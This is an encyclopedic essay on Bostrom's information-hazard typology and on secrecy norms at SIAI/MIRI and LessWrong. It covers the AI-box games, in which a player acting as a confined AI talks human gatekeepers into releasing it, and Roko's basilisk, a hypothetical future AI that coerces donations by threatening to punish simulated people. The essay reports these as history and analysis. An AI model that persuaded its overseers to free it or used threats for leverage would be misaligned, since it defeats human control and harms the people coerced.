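# Information hazards and secrecy norms at MIRI and on LessWrong

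## What is an information hazard, and which communities took up the term?

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus carries such a risk, because someone could use it to make the virus. The ending of a film carries a much smaller one, because hearing it too soon ruins the suspense. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in *Information Hazards*, which he put online as a draft in 2009 and published in a philosophy journal in 2011. The paper classifies at length the ways knowledge can do damage, but it proposes no policy on what anyone should keep secret.

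The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence, and the online forum LessWrong were among those who took up the term. Both also practised secrecy. In 2010 their shared founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted a LessWrong post and banned discussion of its subject, and in 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research internal. Judging whether the term was connected to this secrecy requires checking the dates and separating what people wrote at the time from what they wrote afterwards.

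### The people and their institutions

Bostrom, a Swede who spent most of his career at Oxford, writes about existential risk, which he defines as anything that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently ruin its potential. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre within Oxford's philosophy faculty, and directed it until it closed in April 2024.

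Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) in 2000. It took the name MIRI in 2013. For much of its history, its staff worked on theory that might let people build an AI that is far more capable than they are but still does what they want. In 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, a forum about how to reason and decide better. He had written many of its founding essays for *Overcoming Bias*, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson.

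These circles overlapped before the typology appeared. In the 2009 draft, Bostrom thanked Hanson for comments. He did not thank Yudkowsky but cited him in three footnotes, one of them for the point that people who learn about human biases may only get better at explaining away inconvenient facts. The footnotes show that Bostrom had read Yudkowsky, but they are not evidence that Yudkowsky had read the draft.

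### What counts as an information hazard

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may itself do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside the common cases in which false information hurts people, as when they take a carcinogenic medicine believing it is safe, because many of these cases are obvious. He also left out commands, such as a dictator's "Invade that country!", whose harm does not come from telling anyone a fact.

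An information hazard must involve true information, but that information can be a fact about bad advice or an unsound argument. Bostrom imagined a man, Bob, who takes every sentence of a scripture as literal truth and does whatever it commands. Bob doesn't know that one verse reads "Thou shalt drink sea water". The verse is bad advice, but it is true that the scripture contains it, and learning this would harm Bob. Similarly, an unsound argument can be part of an information hazard if the harm comes from some truth about the argument, such as the fact that certain people believe it.

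An information hazard is also only a risk of harm. Michael Aird wrote Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* (2020) to clear up misuses of the term. He pointed out that a paper about a plausibly dangerous technology can create an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. In the discussion below the post, he added that a risk of some harm does not mean harm on balance, so hazardous information may still be worth sharing. Bostrom had made the same point about technological research. Bostrom also allowed that whether something counts as a risk can depend on whose perspective one takes. A criminal faces an information hazard when somebody might report his whereabouts to the police, but if the arrest would be a good thing, the rest of the world has no reason to call it a risk.

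### The typology

Bostrom classified information hazards in two ways, and the same hazard can be classified under both. One classification is by mode of transfer, the form in which information reaches somebody, and has six categories: data, idea, attention, template, signaling and evocation. Data means specifics, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A template is an example that people copy, sometimes without noticing, such as a bad role model. Signaling covers what an act or remark reveals about the person behind it. Evocation covers vivid presentation, which can stir up states of mind that a dry account of the same event would not.

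Bostrom also sorted information hazards by effect, in a table that groups twenty-seven kinds into six families: adversarial risks, risks to social organisation and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology systems, and risks from development. A single disclosure can be classified both ways. For example, a careless remark about a weak point in a city's defences works by drawing attention, and its effect is to strengthen an enemy.

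Most of the entries have no part in the history of MIRI and LessWrong. Seven do.

An *idea hazard* exists when a general idea creates risk even without the details. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. For people with the right training, the idea of using a fission reaction as an explosive may be all the guidance they need. A demonstration can have a similar effect, because a rival who learns that a bomb has gone off knows that bombs are possible and is more likely to try to build one and to succeed.

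An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to an especially potent idea or data, even if it is already in the open literature. An adversary who wants the most effective way of doing harm has to search through a great many possibilities. If a country's experts talk constantly about defence against viral attack, they suggest to that adversary that viruses may be a better place to look than conventional explosives. "Everyone knows this already" is therefore a weak defence of publication. For the same reason, people who study catastrophic risks in order to prevent them may make those risks worse. Bostrom raised this possibility about his own field, existential risk, and answered it only by saying that one likes to believe such work does more good than harm.

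Some information hazards harm the person who acquires the information. A *commitment hazard* is the risk that learning something will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action. Bostrom introduced the idea with two examples, blackmail and the game of chicken. Blackmail requires a victim who believes that the blackmailer holds damaging information, so someone who has not heard of the threat cannot be blackmailed. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who puts on a blindfold cannot judge the distance between the cars and so cannot reliably swerve at the last moment. A rational opponent who sees the blindfold will give way, but the first driver would lose the game by taking it off. The post that Yudkowsky deleted in 2010 concerned a supposed blackmail threat that could affect only people who had heard of it.

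Bostrom extended the point to nuclear strategy. A threat to launch an all-out nuclear strike is hard to believe because carrying it out would be ruinous. A threat to start a skirmish that might escalate is more credible because it would be less harmful to carry out. Such a threat works only while both sides are unsure how leaders would behave in a crisis, so information that removed this uncertainty would also remove the threat.

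A *knowing-too-much hazard* is the risk that having certain information makes someone a target or causes others to dislike them. When Stalin's wife Nadezhda Alliluyeva died in 1932, apparently by suicide, officials attributed her death to appendicitis, and the people who had found the body were in grave danger because they knew otherwise. Two doctors refused to sign the false death certificate, and a court later sent them to their deaths after a trial that was allegedly about something else. The state became the doctors' enemy because of what they knew, whereas in the blackmail case the adversary already exists and lacks only an informed victim.

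In a *psychological reaction hazard*, information lowers the receiver's well-being by causing sadness, disappointment or another mental effect. Bostrom described a dying woman whose son has been killed in a distant war. If the letter with the news reaches her before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair instead of dying in peace. He did not conclude that anyone should hold back the letter, because she may need to change her will, habits of concealment may erode trust, and on some theories of the good life a pleasant illusion leaves a person worse off.

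Some social norms hold only because people expect one another to keep them. A *norm hazard* arises when information upsets those expectations, which can leave a whole society worse off. For example, honest people prosper when corruption is rare but lose out when it is common, so a true report that corruption is spreading may help it spread. Bostrom also used a worked example to show that accurate information can hurt a group even when none of its members are lying or hostile. Hundreds of fans are driving to the Glastonbury festival and reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each has a hazy memory of the route that gives a 2/3 chance of choosing correctly. The first two cars turn right. The third driver's memory favours left, but two drivers are less likely to both be wrong (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9) than one driver is (1/3), so the third car also turns right, as does every car behind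 it. This leaves a 1/9 chance that everyone gets lost and the organisers cancel the festival. If thick fog had stopped the drivers from seeing which way others turned, about two thirds of the fans would almost certainly have arrived, the festival would have begun, and the rest could have followed the music.

The last type is the *development hazard*, in which progress in a field of knowledge can lead to technological, organisational or economic capabilities with bad consequences, regardless of who is competing with whom. Physicists who worked on quantum and particle theory for the joy of discovery laid the foundations for the bombs that killed, by Bostrom's figure, perhaps 200,000 people. He thought their lack of foresight was excusable, but doubted that later generations, who know of that precedent, would have the same excuse. His candidates for the next such case included biotechnology,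 molecular nanotechnology and AI.

The development hazard bears on AI research more directly than the "artificial intelligence hazard", which LessWrong's reference page *Information Hazards* gives as its example from the typology. Bostrom used the latter phrase for threats that come from a program's cleverness, such as a confined system that persuades its human keepers to let it out. A researcher who wonders whether a new result would help others build dangerous AI faces a development hazard. Bostrom noted that AI can enter the typology in this way, as any other dangerous technology can.

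### What Bostrom advised

Bostrom began his discussion of responses by writing that in many cases it is best to carry on as if the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may outweigh its drawbacks by so much that people still invest too little in finding and spreading it. Ignorance also has dangers, which are often greater. People can tolerate some information risks and insure against others.

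When an information hazard does call for action, censorship and secrecy are only some of the options. A filmgoer who fears spoilers can stop reading reviews. If partial information causes the harm, providing more may fix it. Institutions can also change so that the information no longer does harm. For example, genetic tests could wreck a private health insurance market by letting buyers know more about their own risks than insurers do, but not a system in which the state pays for everyone's care. If information distracts or biases people, presenting it in a better format may be enough.

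Another option is to do less of the research. Bostrom considered a country with a large lead in weapons. If secrets leak faster the further ahead the country is, so that it can never stay more than about one generation ahead of its rivals, then faster research gives both sides more destructive weapons sooner without lengthening the lead. The country does best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable margin. This conclusion depends on a conjecture about leaks for which Bostrom offered no data, but his example separates the decision to make a discovery from the decision to publish it, which are easy to confuse.

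One of Bostrom's two reasons for being wary of suppression was that clumsy attempts often backfire. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it. He cited Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which he thought rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Successful concealment leaves few traces, so well-known examples will overstate how often concealment fails.

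The other reason is that secrecy benefits the people who administer it. Bostrom quoted Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay on national security, that secrecy insiders come from a culture where "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". Kantrowitz argued that they learn to use secrecy to advance themselves, so it is unsurprising that they regard publication as a danger. Bostrom concluded that outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. Even so, a self-interested insider can be right that a given secret is dangerous. Kantrowitz also argued that a country that adopts openness unilaterally, at least in peacetime, ends up militarily stronger. On the other side, Bostrom cited a study of the US Federal Reserve's monetary policy committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts stifled dissent and seemed to lower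 the quality of debate.

Bostrom ended with two general attitudes and did not choose between them. One is to give up the automatic devotion to truth that universities profess, and to ask which areas of knowledge deserve support and which deserve neglect or even obstruction. Scholars tend to favour their own fields, so outsiders would have to take part in that judgement. The other is to stay loyal to free inquiry while admitting that it sometimes does harm. Perhaps the strongest reason for the second attitude, in his view, is a norm hazard, which is itself a type of information hazard. Truth-seeking and honest reporting are fragile norms, and people who allow themselves convenient exceptions may cause them to collapse. The typology can therefore be used to argue against secrecy as well as for it.

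Bostrom did not try to say how strong either case is. He stated that he would not determine how common or serious the harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He also put policy outside the paper's scope, adding in a footnote that he hoped to address some of it in a companion piece. The paper gives no rule for deciding particular cases. Someone who holds back a result because of a development hazard and a colleague who wants it published because of a norm hazard could accept all of his definitions and still have no agreed way to settle the matter. His stated aim was only to draw attention to risks that people overlook and to help create a vocabulary for discussing them.

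### 2009, not 2011

The term was in use by 2009, though accounts usually date it to 2011, the year of the journal version of Bostrom's paper. LessWrong's reference page has credited Bostrom with coining it in a 2011 paper since a contributor created the page in June 2012, according to the revision history kept by the AI Alignment Forum's *Information Hazards* (2012). *Information hazard*, on the EA Forum, also dates Bostrom's introduction of the concept to 2011. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Draft 1.11 of the paper bears the year 2009, and the Internet Archive saved a copy on 22 December 2009. The term may be older still, since a draft with that number presumably had predecessors.

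The two-year difference matters because Yudkowsky deleted the LessWrong post in July 2010. On the usual dating, the term did not yet exist and could not have influenced his decision. In fact, the draft had been online for at least seven months by then, so influence was possible, though not necessarily likely, because a paper on a philosopher's website may go unread for years. Another LessWrong post, also titled *Information Hazards*, announced that Bostrom had "recently posted" the paper, and one commenter wondered whether it had been on the Singularity Institute's website before. That post is undated, so it does not show whether the forum's readers knew the paper by the summer of 2010.

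Bostrom did not revise the paper in response to that summer's events. The blackmail example, which fits the deleted post so well, appears in the same words in the 2009 draft. Between the versions he dropped an epigraph from Ecclesiastes ("he that increaseth knowledge increaseth sorrow"), removed FHI from his affiliation, moved the table from near the end to the close of the second section, thanked a few more people, and trimmed a word or two elsewhere. The definitions and the advice on responses are the same, and both versions mistakenly say that the classification by effect will take five sections, when it takes six. The journal text is therefore a reliable guide to what a reader could have learned from the draft before July 2010.

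### A word with two meanings

As the term spread, people came to use it in different senses. Bostrom's definition covers both information that harms the person who learns it and information that harms others. By 2020, Convergence Analysis considered it a common error to use "information hazard" only for the first kind, which it noted had no settled name of its own.

Yudkowsky (2022), in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, proposed restricting "infohazard" to information that a person would not want to be told, such as the ending of a half-read novel. This narrower usage had supposedly been an error. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that society would prefer nobody knew. His hypothetical example was a cheap way to build nuclear weapons from household materials, which would not hurt the average person to know and might even be profitable. He worried that "infohazard"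 had picked up mystical connotations from its use for information that harms the knower, and that these would carry over to ordinary dangerous secrets. A commenter replied that people in biodefence still used the word in Bostrom's broad sense and that it would be fair to let them keep it.

The disagreement matters in practice because different hazards need different remedies. If information harms the person who reads it, a warning label may be enough, since it lets readers choose whether to continue. A label is not enough for a homemade bomb recipe, because the people most eager to read past it are the ones to worry about. A community that uses one word for both hazards may apply the remedy for one to the other.

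The term "information hazard" alone is poor evidence of what its users were thinking. LessWrong files dozens of posts under "Information Hazards", on subjects from terrorism and biology to AI research policy. One of them, Yudkowsky's April 2007 essay on how knowledge of biases can hurt people, got the label years after it was written.

### Shaping or labelling

Bostrom's vocabulary may have shaped decisions about secrecy at LessWrong and MIRI by helping people notice dangers they would otherwise have missed, or by leading them to choose different remedies. It may instead have only labelled those decisions, in which case the same people would have kept the same secrets without it. Three tests help to distinguish these possibilities.

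The simplest test is whether the term came before the practice. If members of a group were already withholding dangerous ideas before late 2009, the typology cannot have taught them to do it, though it might still have changed how they did it. If the practice began later, that is only weak evidence that the typology influenced it, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been thinking about related dangers for years, and a paper and a policy can both come from the same earlier conversations.

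It is more telling if someone used the typology's distinctions to reach a decision, which takes more than calling something an infohazard. Examples would be a moderator deciding against a ban because it would create an attention hazard, or a research group treating general ideas differently from detailed results when deciding what to release. Reasons that people wrote down at the time are stronger evidence than reasons they gave years later, when the vocabulary was common and could easily have influenced their memories.

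The remaining test is whether groups without the term acted differently. If laboratories or scientific bodies that faced similar dangers wrote similar rules without using the term, it probably did not produce the rules. The comparison can mislead because organisations also differ in money, rivals and purpose. For example, a company may withhold for profit the same information that a charity withholds out of fear. But the concern is plainly older than the term. Bostrom remarked in a footnote that the example of Leo Szilard suggests physicists could have avoided much of their pre-war naivety as early as 1933.

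## How did these communities handle dangerous ideas before they had the term?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues were already withholding information before December 2009, the date of the earliest saved copy of Bostrom's draft. They planned to build AI in a closed team, refused to publish the logs of a well-known experiment, and advertised work on "non-dangerous" parts of AI, which implies that they thought other parts were dangerous. But the reasons they gave were mostly about getting the work done or winning an argument. The fear that true information could do damage came from older sources, several of which Bostrom knew.

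### Physicists, an engineer and a lethal picture

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist in Bostrom's footnote, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in September 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He applied for a patent and in 1936 assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. When he heard about fission in early 1939, he urged physicists in America, Britain and France not to publish measurements that might help Germany build a bomb. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem in New York, reluctantly agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring anyway, and the Americans then published theirs. In 1940 a committee of American physicists began asking journals to hold back papers on uranium, an arrangement that lasted longer.

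Szilard hid a general idea in 1936 and tried to hide specific measurements in 1939. These roughly match what Bostrom later called idea hazards and data hazards. The 1939 campaign failed because one laboratory would not join it, a problem that better definitions would not have solved.

Bostrom focused on whether scientists share the blame for what others do with their discoveries, and did not discuss the campaign. He recounted that Richard Feynman thought he had been right to join the Manhattan Project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be beaten without it. Yudkowsky knew the same history, but he too used it for a purpose other than discussing secrecy. To show how suddenly an AI might improve, he compared a self-improving AI, in a 2008 book chapter on AI risk, to the reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago in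 1942. Whether the reactor's chain reaction grew or died out depended on whether each fission set off, on average, slightly more or slightly less than one other.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that people should give up some research in AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology because of what it could lead to, which is more drastic than doing the research and keeping the results secret. Bostrom cited the essay as a well-known case for taking the harms of discovery seriously.

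Yudkowsky was then planning the opposite. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out how to create an intelligence greater than any human's. He considered nanotechnology the most likely cause of human extinction and wanted AI to arrive first, by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005. Someone who believes he is in such a race cannot accept Joy's remedy. He may still keep secrets, but that will depend partly on whether secrecy slows him down.

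In "BLIT", a 1988 short story, the British writer David Langford imagined computer-generated pictures that kill anyone who looks at them, because the brain cannot process the pattern. A terrorist stencils one on walls at night, wearing goggles that break up his own view of it. In later stories Langford called such pictures basilisks, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance. Bostrom did not mention Langford, but he wrote about what he called the "motif of harmful sensation", citing Medusa and the evil eye. He also gave a real case from 1997, when a flashing explosion in a Japanese cartoon sent 685 children to hospital by ambulance.

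LessWrong's readers later borrowed Langford's word "basilisk" for the argument that Yudkowsky deleted in 2010. The argument only loosely resembles Langford's pictures, which kill even people who don't understand them, because it could supposedly harm only people who understood it.

### Who should see the code?

In his first plan for building AI, *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but be able to redesign itself. He wanted its core to be open source, so that anyone could read, copy and improve the code, because he thought no single project had the resources to write a mind by itself. Volunteers would test the code for faults and contribute ideas, and companies would build an industry on it, much as they had on Linux.

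Yudkowsky gave up the open-source plan soon after SIAI's founding in July 2000. In a note at the top of the document, which he last modified in April 2001, he explained that SIAI now expected a private research team to design the AI, because he understood the problem better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He added that the open-source strategy would still be a valid fallback if the problem proved harder, which suggests that he had not come to regard open AI code as a danger to the world.

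A few months later, a member of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology, asked Yudkowsky why SIAI had no public coding project. The member also asked whether volunteers could damage the mission and whether open-sourcing early work was "a bad thing from your point of view". Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, gave three reasons why open source did not suit AI. Open source works best, he argued, when people already understand what they are building, as they did with Linux, which was not the first system of its kind. It also needs a working program impressive enough to attract volunteers. Finally, it relies on a loosely coordinated team, while AI would need a very close one, especially at the start. In a follow-up, Yudkowsky allowed that a part-time volunteer might work on some well-separated piece of what he called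 "a closed-source project".

None of these reasons concerns misuse, though it would have been natural to mention it in answering the question. He may have worried about misuse and chosen not to say so in a public reply to a stranger. Still, the practical reasons were enough to explain the decision, and they match the ones he had given in the note.

*The Plan to Singularity* contains one example of deliberate withholding that fits Bostrom's later categories very well. Discussing possible government interference, Yudkowsky wrote that he could think of a few plausible laws that would force the project to move to Australia or even China, but he saw "no need to be more specific". Describing the laws would have told opponents which ones to ask for. That is an idea hazard, or an attention hazard if the opponents could have thought of the laws themselves.

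In the same document he considered whether to tone down the more startling claims about superhuman intelligence in case they caused panic. He decided that perhaps he should in introductory material, but not on the advanced websites. He reasoned that opponents would accuse the movement of plotting the end of humanity whatever it admitted to, and that if its members did not spread the idea, someone else would. So by about 2000 he was already asking what an adversary would do with a piece of information, and he sometimes favoured secrecy and sometimes openness. In these cases he wanted to protect his own project rather than to protect the public from a dangerous discovery, although he would have said that the public's survival depended on the project.

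Outsiders noticed that SIAI was not open. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *Open Source AI* (2008) that transparent design would reassure the public that experts they trusted were involved in the decisions. He found SIAI's political position "puzzling" and complained that its long-time leader had expressed contempt for public opinion. His objection was about democratic consent, so arguments about whether AI code is safe to release do not address it.

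The clearest sign that SIAI sorted research by danger is a recruitment notice on LessWrong. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Anna Salamon (2009) listed what visitors were working on, starting with research on "decision theory, anthropic inference, and other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". (Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, and anthropic inference is reasoning about what one's own existence is evidence for.) An early comment on the notice is dated 3 December 2009, so it was up about three weeks before the Internet Archive saved its copy of Bostrom's draft.

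The wording implies that SIAI already considered some AI research dangerous. It doesn't show whether the institute did such research privately, avoided it, or only thought it unsuitable for visitors. The three-week gap is too short to establish which came first, since Bostrom may have shown people his draft earlier in the year. But Salamon used none of his terms, and "non-dangerous" is an ordinary word that she could have chosen without knowing his typology. Several other projects on her list were meant for publication, including popular videos and academic papers on the risks of AI.

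### The AI-box games

SIAI's best-known secret was the content of a few online conversations. People often suggested to Yudkowsky that a powerful AI would be safe on an isolated computer with one channel to its programmers. He would answer that it would persuade somebody to let it out. When one of them could not imagine being persuaded, Yudkowsky offered to play the AI. The other player, the gatekeeper, would talk to him in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not agreed to release him by the end, Yudkowsky would pay.

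By Yudkowsky's account, Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, David McFadzean did so in July for $20, and both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on the two-hour minimum and on secrecy, so after the second game Yudkowsky wrote down fuller rules. The player acting as the AI may not offer real money, make real threats, or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong thing. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out of character. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent.

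Yudkowsky said he kept the logs secret because sceptics would read the argument that had worked, decide that it would not have worked on them, and go on believing that a box could contain an AI. If they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper, he wrote, they could not convince themselves that it would never happen to them. He added that secrecy spared both players embarrassment. He did not suggest that the argument was dangerous to read. The rule also covered attempts that persuaded nobody.

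Six years later, Yudkowsky (2008) reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars to play. They seemed curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played three more games after checking that they could afford to lose. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose. His only hint about his method was that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way". He wrote that the original reasons for secrecy still applied.

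If the players reported them honestly, the games show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to give in. They show much less about a real AI, which might argue better than Yudkowsky or face a stricter guard, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, suggested a way to learn more from the games without releasing a log. Other people could question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer him reasons to hold firm, so that readers could judge how committed he was. In a later LessWrong discussion, *About the AI Box Experiment*, one user insisted that nothing about the chats could rationally convince him until he saw them. Another pointed out that a log could be fake. A genuine log would still have let readers judge whether the winning argument was one a real AI could use, or one that worked only because both players knew it was a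 game.

The secrecy also helped Yudkowsky's reputation. With evident pleasure, he quoted members of another forum who wondered whether the tests were fakes or he was "some kind of evil genius". On his rules page, he told readers that he would not reveal his method and that they should learn to respect "the unknown unknowns". This is a small, fairly good-humoured example of the status that Kantrowitz thought secrets confer. It does not show that Yudkowsky kept the logs private to gain status, but well before 2010 his readers were already somewhat used to taking his word that he knew something they were better off not seeing.

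### Robes for scientists, weeding for forums

Yudkowsky understood by March 2008 that secrecy makes ideas attractive. In *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that people value information more when they believe it is scarce, so they ignore science, which anyone may study, and join cults that hide their teachings. He suggested that people would think natural selection brilliant if they had to pay $2,000 and watch an ox being sacrificed before hearing about it. He imagined a world in which robed initiates guard the findings of physics and biology in vaults, but added that he was not seriously proposing to reverse five hundred years of openness, "at least, not at the moment".

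A practising scientist objected in the comments that research could not survive being kept secret, because it depends on public criticism. This is a good objection to literal secrecy, but Yudkowsky mostly wanted people to give open science the respect they give to mysteries.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy to lead more people to learn the hidden material. The essay is easy to misread as an early defence of hiding dangerous knowledge, as one reader did when LessWrong reran it in 2012. The reader conceded the mistake after someone distinguished secrecy that keeps ideas secret from secrecy that spreads them. In the comments, Yudkowsky described his actual strategy, which was to publish nearly everything. When a commenter asked why he was blogging instead of building an AI, he replied that SIAI had trouble finding staff and explaining itself, so he was writing out the basics in full and would turn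 them into a book. He said teenagers would read it, go on to other books, and come to work for the institute seven years later.

By the spring of 2009, Yudkowsky had also defended deleting what other people write, which is a separate matter from keeping one's own work private. *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* (Yudkowsky, 2009) argued that online communities mostly die because they will not defend themselves. In his account, a fool joins a good discussion and lowers its quality, and the best members leave first because they have other places to go. By the time the members agree that something must be done, the people worth keeping have gone. Academics can think of censorship as a grave sin, he wrote, because high fees and professors' grading already keep fools out of their seminars, while a website that anyone can join has no such barriers.

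He thought people were suspicious of moderators because of an egalitarian instinct against letting anyone become chief. He was usually the first to support moderators, even when they were his opponents, and he thought a community with truly abusive moderators was probably not worth saving. On LessWrong, ordinary users held much of the power to moderate because they could downvote comments, and he urged them to do so without worrying that someone would call it censorship. The essay is listed first among the posts on LessWrong's *Moderation (topic)* page.

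In *Well-Kept Gardens*, Yudkowsky made a general case for firm moderation and for trusting moderators. His argument was that tedious or stupid comments visibly drive readers away, and it didn't depend on information being harmful. A dangerous idea might be well written, interesting and true. Hardly anyone looks for a stupid comment that a moderator has removed, but a moderator who announces that an idea is too dangerous to discuss gives people a reason to look for it. *Well-Kept Gardens* didn't address this problem, but Bostrom's draft warned that clumsy suppression backfires.

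### Oxford and the Singularity Institute

Bostrom's circle and Yudkowsky's were in regular contact by then. Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* in 2006 with FHI's sponsorship. Bostrom and his FHI colleague Anders Sandberg wrote for it, and Yudkowsky published his essay on secret science there. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the blog about how quickly an AI might outgrow human control. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By that time Hanson was also a research associate at FHI.

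Bostrom had also edited Yudkowsky's work. The draft cites two works by Yudkowsky, both chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Bostrom cited the chapter on cognitive biases for his remark about inconvenient facts. He cited the chapter on AI twice, for the claims that an AI with general abilities beyond a human's would endanger humanity's existence and that a self-improving AI would be a severe threat unless its makers designed it correctly.

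In the draft, Bostrom may also have drawn on the AI-box games, which he did not mention. He described a superintelligence that can communicate only with "human gatekeepers via a text interface" and might still "hack or talk its way out of its confinement". The games have the same set-up and also use the word "gatekeeper". Other people had written about confining AI, so the match could be a coincidence, or the idea could have reached him through somebody else. Given how well he knew Yudkowsky's work, it seems more likely that he had the games in mind.

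Yudkowsky's influence on Bostrom is therefore well documented on bias and the dangers of AI but undocumented on secrecy. Bostrom cited nothing by Yudkowsky on whether to publish dangerous results, and he cited Kantrowitz for his warnings about secrecy.

Influence in the other direction, from Bostrom to Yudkowsky, is harder to trace. Bostrom thanked nine people for comments and discussions, including Hanson and Sandberg. None worked for SIAI, but any of them could have passed the draft to Yudkowsky or discussed it with him. The absence of Yudkowsky's name is only weak evidence that he never saw it. The overlap between the two circles doesn't show that either taught the other to worry about dangerous knowledge, because people in both could have read Szilard and Joy. Yudkowsky's writings from before the draft can't settle the question either. The earliest good place to look for Bostrom's influence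 on his decisions about secrecy is what he wrote in July 2010, when he deleted the post.

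## Why was Roko's post deleted in 2010, and did the typology play any part?

In July 2010 Yudkowsky said he deleted the post because it could give people nightmares and because thinking hard about the threat it described might be the one thing that could make the threat real. Neither his reply nor the notice he left when he removed the discussion contains the phrase "information hazard" or the name of any category in Bostrom's typology. He described the episode in those terms in 2014, after the ban had made the post famous.

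### The ideas behind the argument

Roko built on two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), a 2004 proposal about what a superintelligent AI should aim at. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, then act on the answer, so programmers would not have to write down a list of human values. Yudkowsky soon called the proposal obsolete, but people at SIAI and LessWrong were still discussing it as a plan in 2010.

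The other idea concerned how to choose when somebody else can predict the choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's reference page on the affair, gives a version in which both players get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so someone who follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, will defect. But if the other player is an exact copy, the two will choose alike, so each will get either $10 or $1, and cooperating is better. Yudkowsky proposed *timeless decision theory* to get the $10 in such cases. An agent following it chooses as if it were also deciding what every accurate copy or prediction of itself will do. The theory was unfinished in 2010, and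 it produces cooperation only if both players follow it and both know this.

An accurate prediction can serve the same purpose as a copy. In Newcomb's problem, a near-perfect predictor sets out an open box holding $1,000 and a closed box. It puts $1 million in the closed box only if it predicts that the player will leave the open one. The predictor acts first, but its choice depends on what the player will do later. A follower of timeless decision theory takes only the closed box and gets the $1 million.

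### How the threat is supposed to work

Roko Mijic, who posted under his first name, gave a human the role of predictor. LessWrong's page explains his reasoning with two characters, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, an AI that will exist later. Alice knows Bob's program exactly. Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she seems to have a reason to pay.

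If Bob followed causal decision theory, Alice could see from his program that he would never punish her, because by then he could not change her choice. If he follows timeless decision theory, he treats her forecast of him as a copy of his own decision. Because he is the kind of agent that carries out the threat, she forecasts punishment and gives him the money out of fear.

Roko then put an AI built on CEV in Bob's place. About 150,000 people die every day, and such an AI could save many of them, so it would have reason to want to exist as soon as possible. Donations towards reducing existential risk would help bring it about sooner. The AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing people who knew about existential risk but gave less than all of their disposable income. If they had died by the time it arrived, it could punish simulations of them. That threat would frighten only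 people who believed, as Yudkowsky did, that an accurate copy of a person is that person.

Someone who had never heard of the idea would be safe, because a threat cannot influence a person who does not foresee it. Roko thought the AI would be especially likely to target people who had considered his argument, since they were best able to predict its behaviour. Reading the post could therefore turn a safe person into a victim. Roko reckoned that people who ignored existential risk might enjoy a world of plenty, while the less generous half of existing donors would suffer.

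He also offered a way out, which gave the post its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen happens in some branch of reality. A donor could firmly resolve to give away any lottery winnings, then buy a ticket. Roko thought the AI would be satisfied because the donor would win in some branch and give the money away. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

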